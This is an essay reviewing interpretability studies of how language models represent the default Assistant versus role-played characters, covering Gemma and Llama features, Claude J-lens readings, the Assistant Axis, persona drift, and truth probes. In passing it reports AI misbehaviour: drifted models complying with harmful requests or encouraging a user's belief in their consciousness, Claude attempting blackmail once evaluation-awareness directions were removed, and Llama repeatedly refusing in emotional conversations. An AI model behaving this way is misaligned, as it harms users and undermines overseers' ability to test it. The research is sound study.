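The features for the Assistant's habits were active on average in 82 per cent of Assistant samples and 57 per cent of Roleplay samples. One of them, which makes the model comfort the user, was active at least 99 per cent of the time for the Assistant and for every character. This is weak evidence that the characters retain something of the Assistant, because both settings contained the same upset users. Two-thirds of the Roleplay messages were Assistant messages with an added instruction to play a character. A feature for responding to upset users would be active in both settings, whoever was speaking, but the Story setting had no upset user to comfort.

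The identity features are harder to explain this way. At layer 9, a feature that makes the model describe itself as an AI was active in 74 per cent of Jamy's samples and 77 per cent of Jane's, although both are human characters. It was active in 99 per cent of the robot's samples and 47 per cent of Poppy's. At layer 22, a narrower feature for being Google's Gemma model was active in 86 per cent of Assistant samples and 68 per cent of the robot's, but only 11 to 28 per cent of the others'. One would expect this pattern if the characters start from the Assistant and then diverge from it. The number of features present for all five speakers also fell, from 24 at layer 9 to 9 at layer 22.

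Some characters stay closer to the Assistant than others. Jane shared the most tone and concept features with it, while the robot had the strongest Assistant-inducing features. Gemma may represent the Assistant as somewhat like a friendly teacher in manner and somewhat like a machine in nature. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, also tended to treat assigned roles as versions of itself, in one case introducing itself as "your AI Nutritionist".

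By contrast, most features for the Assistant's habits and identity were almost completely inactive in stories. The broad AI feature at layer 9 was the main exception, at 21 per cent. But the second filtering step partly guaranteed this result. It measured how evenly a feature's activity was spread over the six categories (the Assistant, four characters and stories). A standard measure of this, scaled so that perfectly even activity scores 1, is

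evenness = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₆ ln p₆) / ln 6,

where each p is one category's share of the feature's total activity. The researchers discarded features that scored above 0.95.

A feature that is active in every Assistant and Roleplay sample but never in stories scores ln 5 / ln 6, or about 0.90, and passes the filter. If it is also active in 20 per cent of stories, it scores 0.955 and the filter removes it. The filter would therefore have removed any features that the Assistant, the characters and the stories all had in common. The AI feature scores 0.949 by the same formula, so it only just passed.

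This doesn't undermine the finding that assigned characters share features with the Assistant, but it exaggerates how different stories are. The steering results are independent evidence that stories do differ. At layers 9 and 17, adding features for the Assistant's habits changed the Assistant and the assigned characters but not the characters in stories. Some identity features at deeper layers did affect story characters.

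The Assistant may not be entirely absent from stories either. One of the commentary features was active in every story sample and in no others. Taken together, the Assistant-inducing features at layer 9 were about as active in stories as in the Assistant setting. Perhaps the model represents the Assistant as the author rather than a character when it begins a story. A cleaner test would use the same character in both settings, for example by having Gemma play Poppy and then write a story that Poppy narrates. The researchers used different characters to avoid counting features of a particular character as overlap between the settings.

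### Immersed and detached generation

When the researchers subtracted eleven of the narrative features, the text became plainer, as expected, but the Assistant also returned. Either it introduced the story or the characters took on its manner. This suggested that the same features might separate the Assistant from both the characters it is assigned to play and the characters in stories.

To measure the effect, Danilov and colleagues built a direction from the Assistant towards the characters, using the difference between average activations with and without a role-play instruction. They then steered with each feature and measured how far later activations moved along this direction. A feature can cause such a movement just by pointing partly the same way, so they estimated how much movement to expect from 40 random autoencoder features:

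extra movement = measured movement − (a + b × cosine similarity with the direction),

where a and b come from a line fitted to the random features. The eleven narrative features generally moved the model towards the characters when added and towards the Assistant when subtracted. At the layer where each had its largest effect, the extra movement was 1.0 to 3.7 times the typical spread among random features. The upper end is convincing. The lower end isn't, because about one random feature in six would be expected to move the model that far, even without choosing the best layer for each.

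Two of these features, both at layer 9, had especially distinctive activity. The researchers interpret them as parts of what they call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model generates text as a character instead of as an Assistant describing or portraying one. They call the first a launch gate and the second a speech carrier. The table gives the percentage of samples in which each was active at least once.

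| Setting | Launch feature | Speech feature |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| Jamy, the janitor | 100% | 100% |
| Jane, the teacher | 98.3% | 45% |
| Robot | 90.8% | 97.5% |
| Poppy, the dog | 96.7% | 100% |
| Story on request | 100% | 100% |
| Story continued from an opening | 20.5% | 100% |

The launch feature was active on 1 to 3 per cent of tokens, mainly just before the reply. It was mostly inactive when the model continued a story without being asked to, so it may respond to the request to start a narrative. The speech feature was active on 21 to 43 per cent of tokens and stayed active over stretches of character speech.

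Lyra normally adjusted her spectacles and smoothed her velvet robe before greeting the user. When the researchers subtracted the speech feature, she began, "Okay, hello! I'm Lyra, and I'm the archivist here." When they added the feature in the Assistant setting and asked the model its name, it produced dreamy prose about sunlight on a screen.

In these examples, the speech feature could represent whether the model is immersed in the character or detached from it, but it could also represent literary style. The two are hard to tell apart because an ornate reply sounds like the character, while a plain one sounds like an Assistant playing a part. Jane, whose manner was closest to the Assistant's, also activated the feature least. A test could separate the two explanations by comparing a character who speaks plainly, such as a laconic mechanic, with an Assistant that writes its own factual answers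 in florid prose. If the feature represents immersion, it should be active for the mechanic and inactive for the florid Assistant.

It is also unclear how much the model relies on these features. An autoencoder feature's activation can't fall below zero, so subtracting twice its peak pushes the model into states it wouldn't normally reach. Ablation is a gentler test, but in a preliminary check the researchers found that ablating a single feature rarely changed the related behaviour. They suggest that other features carry the same information. This is plausible, but it leaves the evidence for these features resting on the effects of adding and subtracting them, without showing that the behaviour depends on them.

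### Immersion without a role-play prompt

In a small share of the Assistant samples, the features for immersion were active even though nobody had asked for a character or a story. The speech feature was most often active when the user expressed stress (23 per cent) or anger (16 per cent), and it was also active for some playful messages (about 6 per cent). One user jokingly called the model a "wise digital oracle" and asked it to settle an argument with a coworker. Gemma began its reply with a stage direction about adjusting its "digital spectacles". With the speech feature subtracted, Gemma gave an ordinary offer of help instead.

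Some replies were less theatrical. When a user had been stuck on a piece of writing for three days, Gemma offered sympathy and a plan, and it did much the same with the feature subtracted. The feature was also weaker in the Assistant setting, where it averaged 68 when active, compared with 202 to 341 for the four characters. Low activity may accompany a warm or informal reply rather than a real change of mode.

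A similar feature in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at layer 15, separated the settings more cleanly than either Gemma feature. It was active in at least 99.8 per cent of Roleplay samples, all of the requested stories and 86 per cent of the continued stories, but in none of the Assistant samples.

In a small follow-up experiment, Qwen-3.7 Max played the user in ten-turn conversations, starting from 12 emotional and 12 neutral messages. In the emotional conversations, Gemma's speech feature was high from the first turn and averaged 72 per cent of its usual role-play level. Llama's feature started at zero and reached its usual role-play level by the fourth turn. Both features stayed nearly inactive in the neutral conversations.

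The researchers conclude that Gemma enters the immersed mode immediately while Llama drifts into it. But the difference in timing is partly a result of how they chose the emotional messages. They picked ones that had already activated the feature in Gemma, which guaranteed an immediate response only in that model. Llama's feature was inactive in all 7,500 Assistant samples, which is better evidence that Llama is slower to respond. The researchers also instructed the simulated user to keep up its emotional story and "deepen the immersion", which encouraged drift.

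Llama didn't always behave theatrically when its immersion feature was highly active. In three of the emotional conversations, it repeatedly refused on safety grounds instead. The feature may encourage immersion without being enough to produce it, or refusing may override the feature's effect.

Llama also showed the broader pattern. Its Assistant setting shared 45, 27 and 34 features with Roleplay at the three layers studied, but only 0, 2 and 4 with Story. Features for the Assistant's habits and identity were active in 74 per cent of Assistant samples, 56 per cent of Roleplay samples and at most 0.1 per cent of stories. Llama's autoencoders were trained separately, so the result is unlikely to come from a quirk of Gemma or its autoencoders. But both experiments used the same messages, characters and filters, so the upset users and the filter that removes evenly active features could have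 affected both models' results in the same way.

### "Disclaimer" and "fictional" in Claude

The features in Gemma and Llama suggest that some of the Assistant's traits persist when the model plays a character, but they don't show whether the model represents the character as an act. An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* addresses this question more directly. It applied the J-lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model, at the token that marks the start of the Assistant's turn.

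The researchers compared three kinds of conversation. In the first, the prompt identified the model as Claude. In the second, the prompt assigned it one of 40 characters, including a demon, a cynic, a parent and a poet. The third kind consisted of 12 longer conversations in which the Assistant gradually drifted from its usual character without an assigned role. A different model had written these conversations, and the researchers gave them to Claude as if the earlier replies were its own.

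When Claude had an assigned role or had drifted, "disclaimer" and "fictional" were often among the ten highest-ranked words. Neither word ranked highly when the prompt identified the model as Claude, or when the researchers gave the same conversations to its base model. "Disclaimer" appeared in none of the conversations and "fiction" only rarely, so Claude was not simply repeating words from the text.

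The researchers interpret this as a sign that Claude represents itself as playing someone else and registers that the coming reply differs from what it would normally say. The comparison with the base model suggests that this develops during post-training. The interpretation also fits other signs of self-monitoring in the same model. For example, when the researchers made Claude begin an answer by choosing an option it had earlier rejected, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens.

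The two words could have other explanations. The J-lens lists words the model is disposed to say, so "disclaimer" might reflect a tendency to add a warning to replies in character. Post-training could create that tendency without giving the model any representation of itself as a performer. "Fictional" might describe the conversation rather than the speaker, as it would if a user asked about the plot of a novel. Elsewhere, the researchers treat "fictional" as a sign that the model suspects a test.

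Another model wrote the earlier replies in the drifting conversations, which raises a further problem. Claude might have detected text that it would not have written, whether or not the character had drifted. A useful control would be conversations without drift written by that other model. If "disclaimer" and "fictional" appeared there too, they would be poor evidence that Claude had noticed a change of character.

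The experiment also didn't test whether either word affects the reply. Related experiments on the same model show that words in the J-lens can contribute to behaviour in one situation and have no visible effect in another. In one test, Claude had the chance to blackmail an executive. After a set of directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" was removed, Claude said that the situation was a test in 3 per cent of its replies, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. However, when "BUT" appeared in the J-lens after a choice that Claude had earlier rejected, Claude still argued for that choice 88 per cent of the time.

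Researchers could test the role-play result by removing the directions for "disclaimer" and "fictional" while Claude plays a character. If these directions help Claude keep itself separate from the character, removing them should make it break character less often and make it less likely to admit it is an AI when asked. Removing the directions for two unrelated words should have neither effect.

### The Assistant as a reference point

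A third experiment, in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), tests self-recognition in a larger Llama model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model summarised 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. It then read the summaries as each character, and as the Assistant, and judged whether it had written them. As the pirate, it judged that it had written the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but as the dragon, it judged that it had written the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30.

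G. looked for a rule that could predict these judgements from the model's uncertainty about each next word, measured by its entropy, H. For characters close to the Assistant, low uncertainty was itself a fairly good predictor, so the librarian tended to claim text that the librarian found predictable. For more distinctive characters, a comparison with the Assistant worked better:

advantage = H(read as the Assistant) − H(read as the character).

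If the Assistant's uncertainty about a summary is 2.0 and the pirate's is 1.2, the advantage is 0.8, and the pirate is relatively likely to claim the summary. G. then replaced the Assistant in this formula with each of the other characters. For seven of the eight most distinctive characters, the Assistant was among the three best of 23 reference points. No other character was as consistently useful, although the Assistant was not always the best.

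G. suggests that a model in character judges whether it wrote a text partly based on whether the Assistant would have written it. The evidence is correlational, and the character's and the Assistant's uncertainties come from separate runs with different prompts, so the model playing the pirate might not calculate the Assistant's uncertainty at all. For characters left out when fitting the rule that predicts these judgements, the correlation between predicted and actual judgements was a moderate 0.47.

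### What the studies support together

The Gemma and Claude experiments are both evidence against the idea that an assigned role completely replaces the Assistant. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) provides further evidence, because prompting models to speak as historical figures left their internal representation of what is true largely unchanged. In Gemma, a character keeps some of the Assistant's habits and identity, while in Claude, words that could label the reply as an act appear before the reply begins. Either could occur without the other. A model might comfort users in every role out of habit without representing any of the roles as an act, or it might label a role as fictional while dropping all of the Assistant's habits.

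Danilov and colleagues showed that strongly manipulating their features can change behaviour, but they tested only two fairly small models and four mild characters. The Claude experiment covers ten times as many assigned characters in a stronger model but includes no intervention. The causal evidence is therefore better for the features that Gemma's characters share with the Assistant than for anything like an awareness of performing. Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that even in Gemma, the shared features don't show whether a character is an altered version of the Assistant or a new speaker built partly from the same components.

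Gemma's characters normally speak in the immersed mode, while the words read from Claude suggest some distance from the role. Both results could be right if the distance is greatest before the reply. The Claude readings come only from the start of the turn, whereas Gemma's speech feature is active while the character talks. The J-lens works on open-weight models, so researchers could apply it to Gemma and check whether "fictional" appears when the launch feature is active, then fades as the speech feature becomes active.

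## The default Assistant and how models drift away from it

Gemma's assigned characters kept some of the Assistant's features, and some characters kept more than others. *The Assistant Axis* proposes measuring how far a model is from its default character along a single direction in activation space, which runs from played roles to the default Assistant. This offers a way to track the distance through a conversation and to detect persona drift, in which a model moves away from the Assistant without being assigned a role.

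### Constructing the axis

The researchers studied three post-trained models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, including consultant, gamer, ghost and hive, and gave each role five system prompts, which are instructions placed ahead of the conversation. Under each prompt, each model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, for a total of 1,200 replies per role.

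Another language model judged whether each reply played the role fully, partly (while still identifying as an AI), or not at all. For each role, the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens of the fully played replies, and separately over those of the partly played ones. They called these averages role vectors and kept those based on at least ten replies. One role could therefore have two vectors, and each model had between 377 and 463 in total.

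They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 of these components accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among the role vectors. The first component had roles such as the bard, the ghost and the bohemian at one end, and the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant at the other. The order of the roles along it was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

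The default Assistant was not one of the 275 roles, so the researchers located it by asking the same questions without assigning a role and averaging the activations. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default was only 0.03 from one end of the first component, but between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the next nine.

The method didn't force the default Assistant to lie at the end of the roles' main line of variation, so its position there is good evidence that closeness to the Assistant is a major way these models distinguish characters. However, the partly played roles may have contributed to this result. The model still called itself an AI in those replies, so the set of points already contained a contrast between more and less Assistant-like versions of the same role.

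The researchers defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as a difference of means at each layer:

axis = mean(default replies) − mean(fully played roles).

At the middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in all three models. The researchers recommend this definition for other models, where the first component might represent something else. A reply's position is how far its average activation extends along the axis, and a high position means the reply is close to the default.

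The axis may also capture style, because the averages cover every token of the replies, and ghosts and bards write differently from consultants. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) applied the J-lens to the axis in Qwen3-32B in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. The words at the Assistant end were nouns related to giving assistance, while those at the other end were mostly Chinese literary terms. A low position could therefore mean that the model has taken on another character, or only that it is writing literary prose. Gemma's feature for character speech had the same ambiguity.

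### Steering along the axis

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers chose 50 roles near the Assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger. Models usually accept such roles while still calling themselves AIs. The researchers then asked questions such as "Who are you?" while steering the models away from the Assistant.

With steering, all three models became more likely to lose their AI identity. Without steering, Qwen in the role of an economist named the Alibaba laboratory that developed it when asked where it came from. With steering, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. In the role of a debugger, steered Qwen introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Llama was the most likely to take on a new identity, and it took on human and nonhuman ones about equally often. Gemma's new identities were more often nonhuman.

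With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose whatever their role. We would expect this if the axis also encodes literary style. But the axis seems to influence who the model presents itself as too, since a change in style would not obviously make a model in the role of an economist claim a birthplace. Steering towards the Assistant made models less likely to comply when a prompt cast them as a harmful character.

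### The axis in other languages

The original axis came from English replies. Yoo and colleagues rebuilt it in Qwen3-32B for 31 languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Their English version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the original, so the smaller sample was adequate. Its similarity to the axes for the other 30 languages averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili.

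Noise explains little of the difference between the Swahili and English axes. Two independent Swahili axes had a similarity of 0.886, and two English ones had a similarity of 0.969. If the underlying Swahili and English directions were identical, noise should reduce their measured similarity only to about √(0.886 × 0.969) ≈ 0.93. Languages with more text on the web generally had axes closer to the English one, but Chinese was an exception, with a similarity of only 0.62.

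Default replies in every other language also lay further from the Assistant end of the English axis than English ones did. Yoo and colleagues suggest that a model replying in a language with little training text may already be closer to playing a role. Alternatively, the English axis may overlap slightly with the difference between English and, say, Swahili text. A Swahili reply would then lie further from the Assistant end whatever character the model was in. Comparing positions within one language avoids this problem.

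The English axis still worked well for steering in other languages. When the researchers steered Qwen away from the Assistant on prompts that cast it as a harmful character, it gave harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often with each language's own axis than with the English one. The part the axes share may account for most of the effect.

### What exists before post-training

A base model may already represent the kinds of character from which post-training builds the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* tested this by steering the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B with the axis taken from post-trained models. The steered base models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times for each steering strength.

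Steering towards the Assistant made speakers more likely to have supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less likely to have a spiritual or religious purpose. They also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. The direction therefore had a related meaning before post-training. The researchers suggest that the Assistant inherits much from helpful human characters in the training text and later acquires other associations, such as being an AI.

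They also ran the base version of Gemma on replies written by the post-trained version and found nearly the same principal components. This is weaker evidence for the same idea, because both versions processed the same replies in the voices of bards, consultants and other characters. Both would represent many of the same differences between the replies even if only one version used those differences to determine which character to play.

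In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked at when such directions first appear. They used OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have published copies saved at many points during its first stage of training. They traced the directions for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) rather than the Assistant Axis itself.

For each trait, the researchers described a person named Alex who had it, then asked what Alex would do in some situation, such as finding a neighbour's lost wallet. They did the same for an Alex with the opposite trait. A judge model removed continuations that were incoherent or didn't show the intended trait, and the researchers took the difference of means between the two sets.

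This produced directions that could steer the model after only 0.22 per cent of pretraining. The directions may have existed even earlier, when the model wrote too poorly for the method to work. Some traits developed later than others. Steering towards evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens of training text, while steering towards humour still barely worked at the end of pretraining.

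Directions from very early in pretraining could also steer the fully post-trained model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Post-training mostly weakened the effect of steering. The effect for evil and sycophancy dropped when the developers trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, while the effect for impoliteness dropped earlier, when they trained the model to imitate examples.

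Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second model, Apertus-8B. The main exception was the evil trait, for which directions from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the post-trained model. The results fit the idea that post-training selects and adjusts traits a model can already represent, but they don't show that a post-trained model normally uses these early directions.

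### Drift by type of conversation

*The Assistant Axis* studied drift by simulating four types of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk, and philosophical discussion about AI. Each type had five invented users with 20 topics each, giving 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user. The model under study had no system prompt, so it started without an assigned role.

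In the coding and writing conversations, the models moved slightly but stayed within the Assistant's usual range. In the therapy-like and philosophical ones, they moved much further towards the role-playing end. This happened in all three models and with all three simulated users. When one user insisted that Qwen was conscious, Qwen hedged at first but later wrote, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." In a separate experiment, models that had moved further from the Assistant were more likely to comply with a harmful request.

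The researchers also grouped the users' messages by meaning and compared the groups that preceded the highest and lowest positions.

| Messages that preceded high positions | Messages that preceded low positions |
|---|---|
| Limited tasks, such as writing a checklist | Disclosures of emotional vulnerability |
| Technical questions | Pressure to reflect on the model's own workings |
| Practical how-to questions | Demands to describe what an experience is like |
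| Requests to edit or refine a text | Requests to write in a particular voice |

In its summary of the work, Anthropic says the models begin to role-play other characters in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. The case studies support this for some conversations, such as the one in which Qwen encouraged the user's beliefs. The average positions are harder to interpret, because a sympathetic reply to a grieving user differs in tone from a bug fix and would probably have a lower position even if the same Assistant wrote both. A fairer test would compare replies to the same message, such as a question about a recipe, after a coding conversation and after an emotional one.

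Simulated users may also have contributed to the drift, because language models influence one another's style. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies ended up in a region characteristic of that model. When two different models debated, each tended to move towards the other's region, though some moved more than others. Claude Haiku had a strong pull on its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. These regions describe the text of the replies, not the models' activations.

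A simulated user whose messages grow more and more intense might therefore draw out more intense replies than a real person would. Because the results agreed across three simulated users, the drift is unlikely to come from the habits of just one of them, but it could come from habits that all three share.

### A different result from coding sessions

Coding conversations may not keep models as close to their usual manner as these results suggest. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions between people and coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs. They copied a session at some point, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and discarded the copy. As a control, they asked the same question after filler text of the same length. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how closely it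 kept to the Assistant's usual manner.

17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after one long real session than after the filler. In one example, a model that would normally deny having preferences chose Python. In a later extension to newer models, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly shifted.

The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on the judge. When five judge models scored the replies across many sessions, even the direction of the average shift differed between judges. But simple counts of features such as hedging and expressive language also differed between replies after the long session and replies after the filler, which suggests some change was real.

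The shift was already present at the first point tested in each session and declined slightly afterwards. It also persisted through compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of a session with a summary to save space. Across 169 compactions, the average shift changed by only 0.03 points. Text from unrelated sessions, or from the same session in shuffled order, had a similar effect. The models seem to have responded to being in the middle of coding work rather than gradually drifting away from the Assistant.

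These results can be consistent with the small drift along the axis in coding conversations. The axis measurements covered replies to the coding requests themselves, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with a personal question. A model could stay close to the Assistant while it fixes a bug and still answer the personal question more casually than it would in a new chat. Naming a favourite programming language is also a much smaller departure from the Assistant than claiming to have been born in São Paulo.

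### Does the model store its mode?

A model that drifts over many turns might have a persistent state that each message pushes a little further from the Assistant. Or it might infer its character again on every turn from the conversation so far, in which case its position would change mainly because the user's messages changed.

*The Assistant Axis* tested how well each user message predicted the next reply's position on the axis, using 15,000 messages for each model. A linear model, given each message as a list of numbers representing its meaning, explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the reply's position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how much the position had changed since the previous reply.

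This is roughly what we would expect if the model worked out its position afresh after each message. Suppose each message has a score for how Assistant-like a reply it calls for, and the position always equals that score. The latest message would then predict the position perfectly, but it wouldn't reliably predict the change in position. A message with a score of 8 would raise the position by 1 if the previous score was 7, and lower it by 1 if the previous score was 9. If each message instead moved a stored position by an amount specific to that message, it would predict the change well and the position poorly.

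The results are evidence against this simple kind of stored state, but they don't show that the history is irrelevant. A user's tenth message is partly a response to the model's first nine replies. If the model has begun to claim that it is conscious, the user's next message is likely to mention this, so the message can predict the model's position without causing it. The test needs to include the position of the previous reply as a second predictor. If that improved the prediction for equally worded messages, the earlier position would have an effect beyond its influence on what the user wrote.

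### What carries over between turns

The software running a language model usually caches keys and values for each token, so that the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. Attention heads use the keys to score tokens, and the values hold the information that later positions receive. The model has no separate memory in which it could record a change of persona, such as "I am now a ghost".

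Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, calculate how much information from earlier tokens a model can use. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values, so at the 101st token it can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 earlier values, each a list of 128 numbers.

If the software deletes the cache, the same model can rebuild almost exactly the same keys and values from the text. The useful question is therefore whether the model infers its character again from the words of its earlier replies or uses activations from those replies that already represent the character.

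To separate the two, Beckmann and Butlin changed the cached activations without changing the text. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had come to describe itself as conscious. They then moved the activations in layers 32 to 47 towards the Assistant by about 15 per cent, only at the tokens of Qwen's earlier replies. When asked "who are you?", Qwen called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten attempts before the edit and a language model in all ten after it.

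The researchers also asked 12 other questions about topics such as experience and safety. A judge scored the replies from 0 (fully Assistant-like) to 9 (fully like the conscious character), and the average fell from 5.5 to 2.1. Every word of the conversation was the same, so Qwen must have been able to take its character from the activations of its earlier replies. The experiment covers only one conversation in one model, and it doesn't show how much Qwen normally relies on those activations.

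In a second experiment on the same conversation, Beckmann and Butlin measured Qwen's position while it was reading the user's messages. In one version, they let Qwen drift as usual. In the other, they kept its position close to the Assistant whenever it was writing, but did not interfere while it was reading. Qwen's positions in the two versions were very different during its own replies but almost identical during the user's messages.

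Beckmann and Butlin conclude that Qwen uses the axis to represent the user during these messages, whichever character it is replying as. The near-identical readings show that Qwen's current character had little effect on its position while it read, but they could reflect the style of the user's text without representing the user as a person. One could test this by having a sober user quote a mystical passage and a mystical user quote a technical manual. If the axis represents the user, the readings should depend more on who is writing than on the quoted words.

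### The Assistant's reactions while it reads

Although Qwen's character has little effect on the axis while it reads, the experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggest that in Claude the Assistant appears before the reply begins. The researchers applied the J-lens to a post-trained Claude model and its base model as both read the same message from a user. In one version the user reported taking 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a standard dose, and in the other 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose. Both versions added that all the pain was gone.

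At the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", the top words in the post-trained model included "safe" and "maximum" for the lower dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the higher one. In the base model, they were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. The post-trained model had assessed the danger before the end of the user's message. The base model gave a similar reply, but represented the ideas behind it less strongly while reading.

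Nine other messages mentioned a recent death in passing while asking for practical help, for example with preserving a late relative's letters. Words such as "sorry", "grief" and "sympathy" ranked near the top in both models once the reply began. In the post-trained model, they also tended to rank near the top during the user's message, more so than in the base model. The researchers suggest this is because a post-trained model, unlike a base model, no longer needs to predict the user's next word, so training can put the positions in the user's message to use in preparing the reply.

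It is less clear whether these reactions are specific to the Assistant. A doctor would also think that 8,000 mg is dangerous, and most people would be sorry about a death. Researchers could test this by giving Claude a callous character to play before it reads about the dead relative. If "sorry" is specific to the Assistant, it should rank lower during the user's message. If it ranks just as highly, it may be a general assessment that any character could use.

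### How the two results may fit together

A position on the axis describes an activation along only one direction. When a model reads about an overdose, its position could reflect the user's writing while other directions represent the danger. The experiments also differed, because Beckmann and Butlin changed the character Qwen was replying as, whereas the Claude experiment compared a model before and after post-training. Qwen may also process users' messages differently from Claude.

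Both kinds of information can reach the reply through the cache. When Claude starts to write, attention can draw on the representation of danger that Claude formed while reading the user's message, and on Claude's earlier replies, which may carry information about its current character. On this account, the model computes its mode afresh for each reply, but partly from the results of earlier computation. Nobody has tested the whole account in one model.

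A case study in *The Assistant Axis* suggests that the latest message and the earlier conversation both affect how far a model is from the Assistant. The first message told Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen started far from the Assistant. It moved further away when the user asked about the broker's background, and moved back toward the Assistant when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. But Qwen returned to the Assistant's usual range only after several such explanations, and one would probably have been enough if only the latest message mattered.

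By then Qwen's behaviour had also changed. It had consistently provided unethical information earlier in the conversation, but now it refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. Familiar requests seem able to restore the Assistant state, even after the model has been told to be someone else.

### Falling back to the default

A model can also return to its default when its users want it to stay in character. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated an incident with Paul, a personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. The software regularly sent Paul an automated message, or heartbeat, to keep it checking for tasks. After several heartbeats, the user greeted the agent on Discord. In its reply, the agent referred to Paul as someone else and denied that it could communicate through Discord.

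Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repetitive messages had gradually displaced the character. But the problem never occurred in 46 tests that kept Paul's description in the system prompt on every turn, including a replay of the original conversation. The cause was a software fault that included the description only when a session began. On later turns, the model still received the earlier conversation, but the system prompt no longer contained the instruction to be Paul.

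Recreating the fault produced at least one sign of the problem in 37 of 40 sessions, compared with none of the 20 sessions where the description was always present. One heartbeat had about the same effect as 15. When the description returned, the agent acted as Paul again in all 10 sessions tested.

The missing description was not always enough to cause visible confusion. When a conversation with a person, full of details about Paul, replaced the heartbeats, the agent never treated Paul as someone else in 20 tests. Fraile Navarro acknowledges that the two conditions differ in content as well as in whether a person was involved, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

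The way attention works suggests one explanation. The system prompt comes before everything else, so removing text from it changes the activations at every later position. Paul's old replies were still in the conversation, but the model now processed them without the instruction that had made it treat them as its own. If a model takes its character partly from the activations of its earlier replies, as in the Qwen experiment, removing the description would have weakened that influence too. After a heartbeat, the model had also written its most recent reply without the description. These experiments measured only behaviour, so this explanation remains untested.

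The change could also be hard to notice. When Fraile Navarro removed Paul's name from the user's greeting, none of 10 agents without the description showed confusion about who Paul was, but all 10 said they were Claude when asked who they were. In other sessions, the user sometimes restored normal conversation by contradicting the confused agent. Of 18 agents that recovered this way, only one then identified itself as Paul, compared with all 17 that had kept the description. Fraile Navarro revised the scoring rules for this comparison after coders disagreed, but the original rules gave similar results (0 of 18 against 15 of 17).

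The name an agent gives is only one part of playing a character. An agent could call itself Claude and still keep Paul's tone and knowledge of the user. Similarly, when Gemma played a janitor and a teacher, its feature for describing oneself as an AI stayed active.

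## How a mode changes what other internal readings mean

The AI feature that stayed active while Gemma played a janitor is evidence about the janitor only if it means the same thing in that role as in the Assistant role. Researchers usually find a direction while the model is the Assistant, then use it to interpret the model in other roles. Beckmann and Butlin's experiment gave one reason for caution, since the Assistant Axis seemed to track Qwen's own character while Qwen wrote but the user while Qwen read.

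Most of the evidence on this problem concerns truth probes, which are linear probes trained to separate true statements from false ones.

### How one probe can label a statement both ways

When a model acts as the Assistant, the statements it makes are mostly true, because post-training rewards accurate answers. A probe trained on the Assistant could therefore work equally well on its training data by detecting truth or by detecting what the current speaker would say.

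Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first represents whether a statement is true, and the second whether the current speaker would assert it. For the Assistant, true statements give (3, 4) and false ones give (−3, −4). The difference of means is (6, 8), and dividing it by its length, 10, gives the probe's direction, v = (0.6, 0.8). A positive reading counts as "true".

The model then plays a flat-earther. The first number stays the same, but the second changes sign for claims about the shape of the Earth.

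| Statement | Assistant | Reading | Flat-earther | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is round | (3, 4) | 5 | (3, −4) | −1.4 |
| The Earth is flat | (−3, −4) | −5 | (−3, 4) | 1.4 |

The probe now labels the flat-Earth claim "true", although the number that represents truth hasn't changed. A probe using the direction (1, 0) would have been just as accurate on the Assistant, and its label would not have flipped. To find that direction, researchers would need training examples in which the two numbers disagree.

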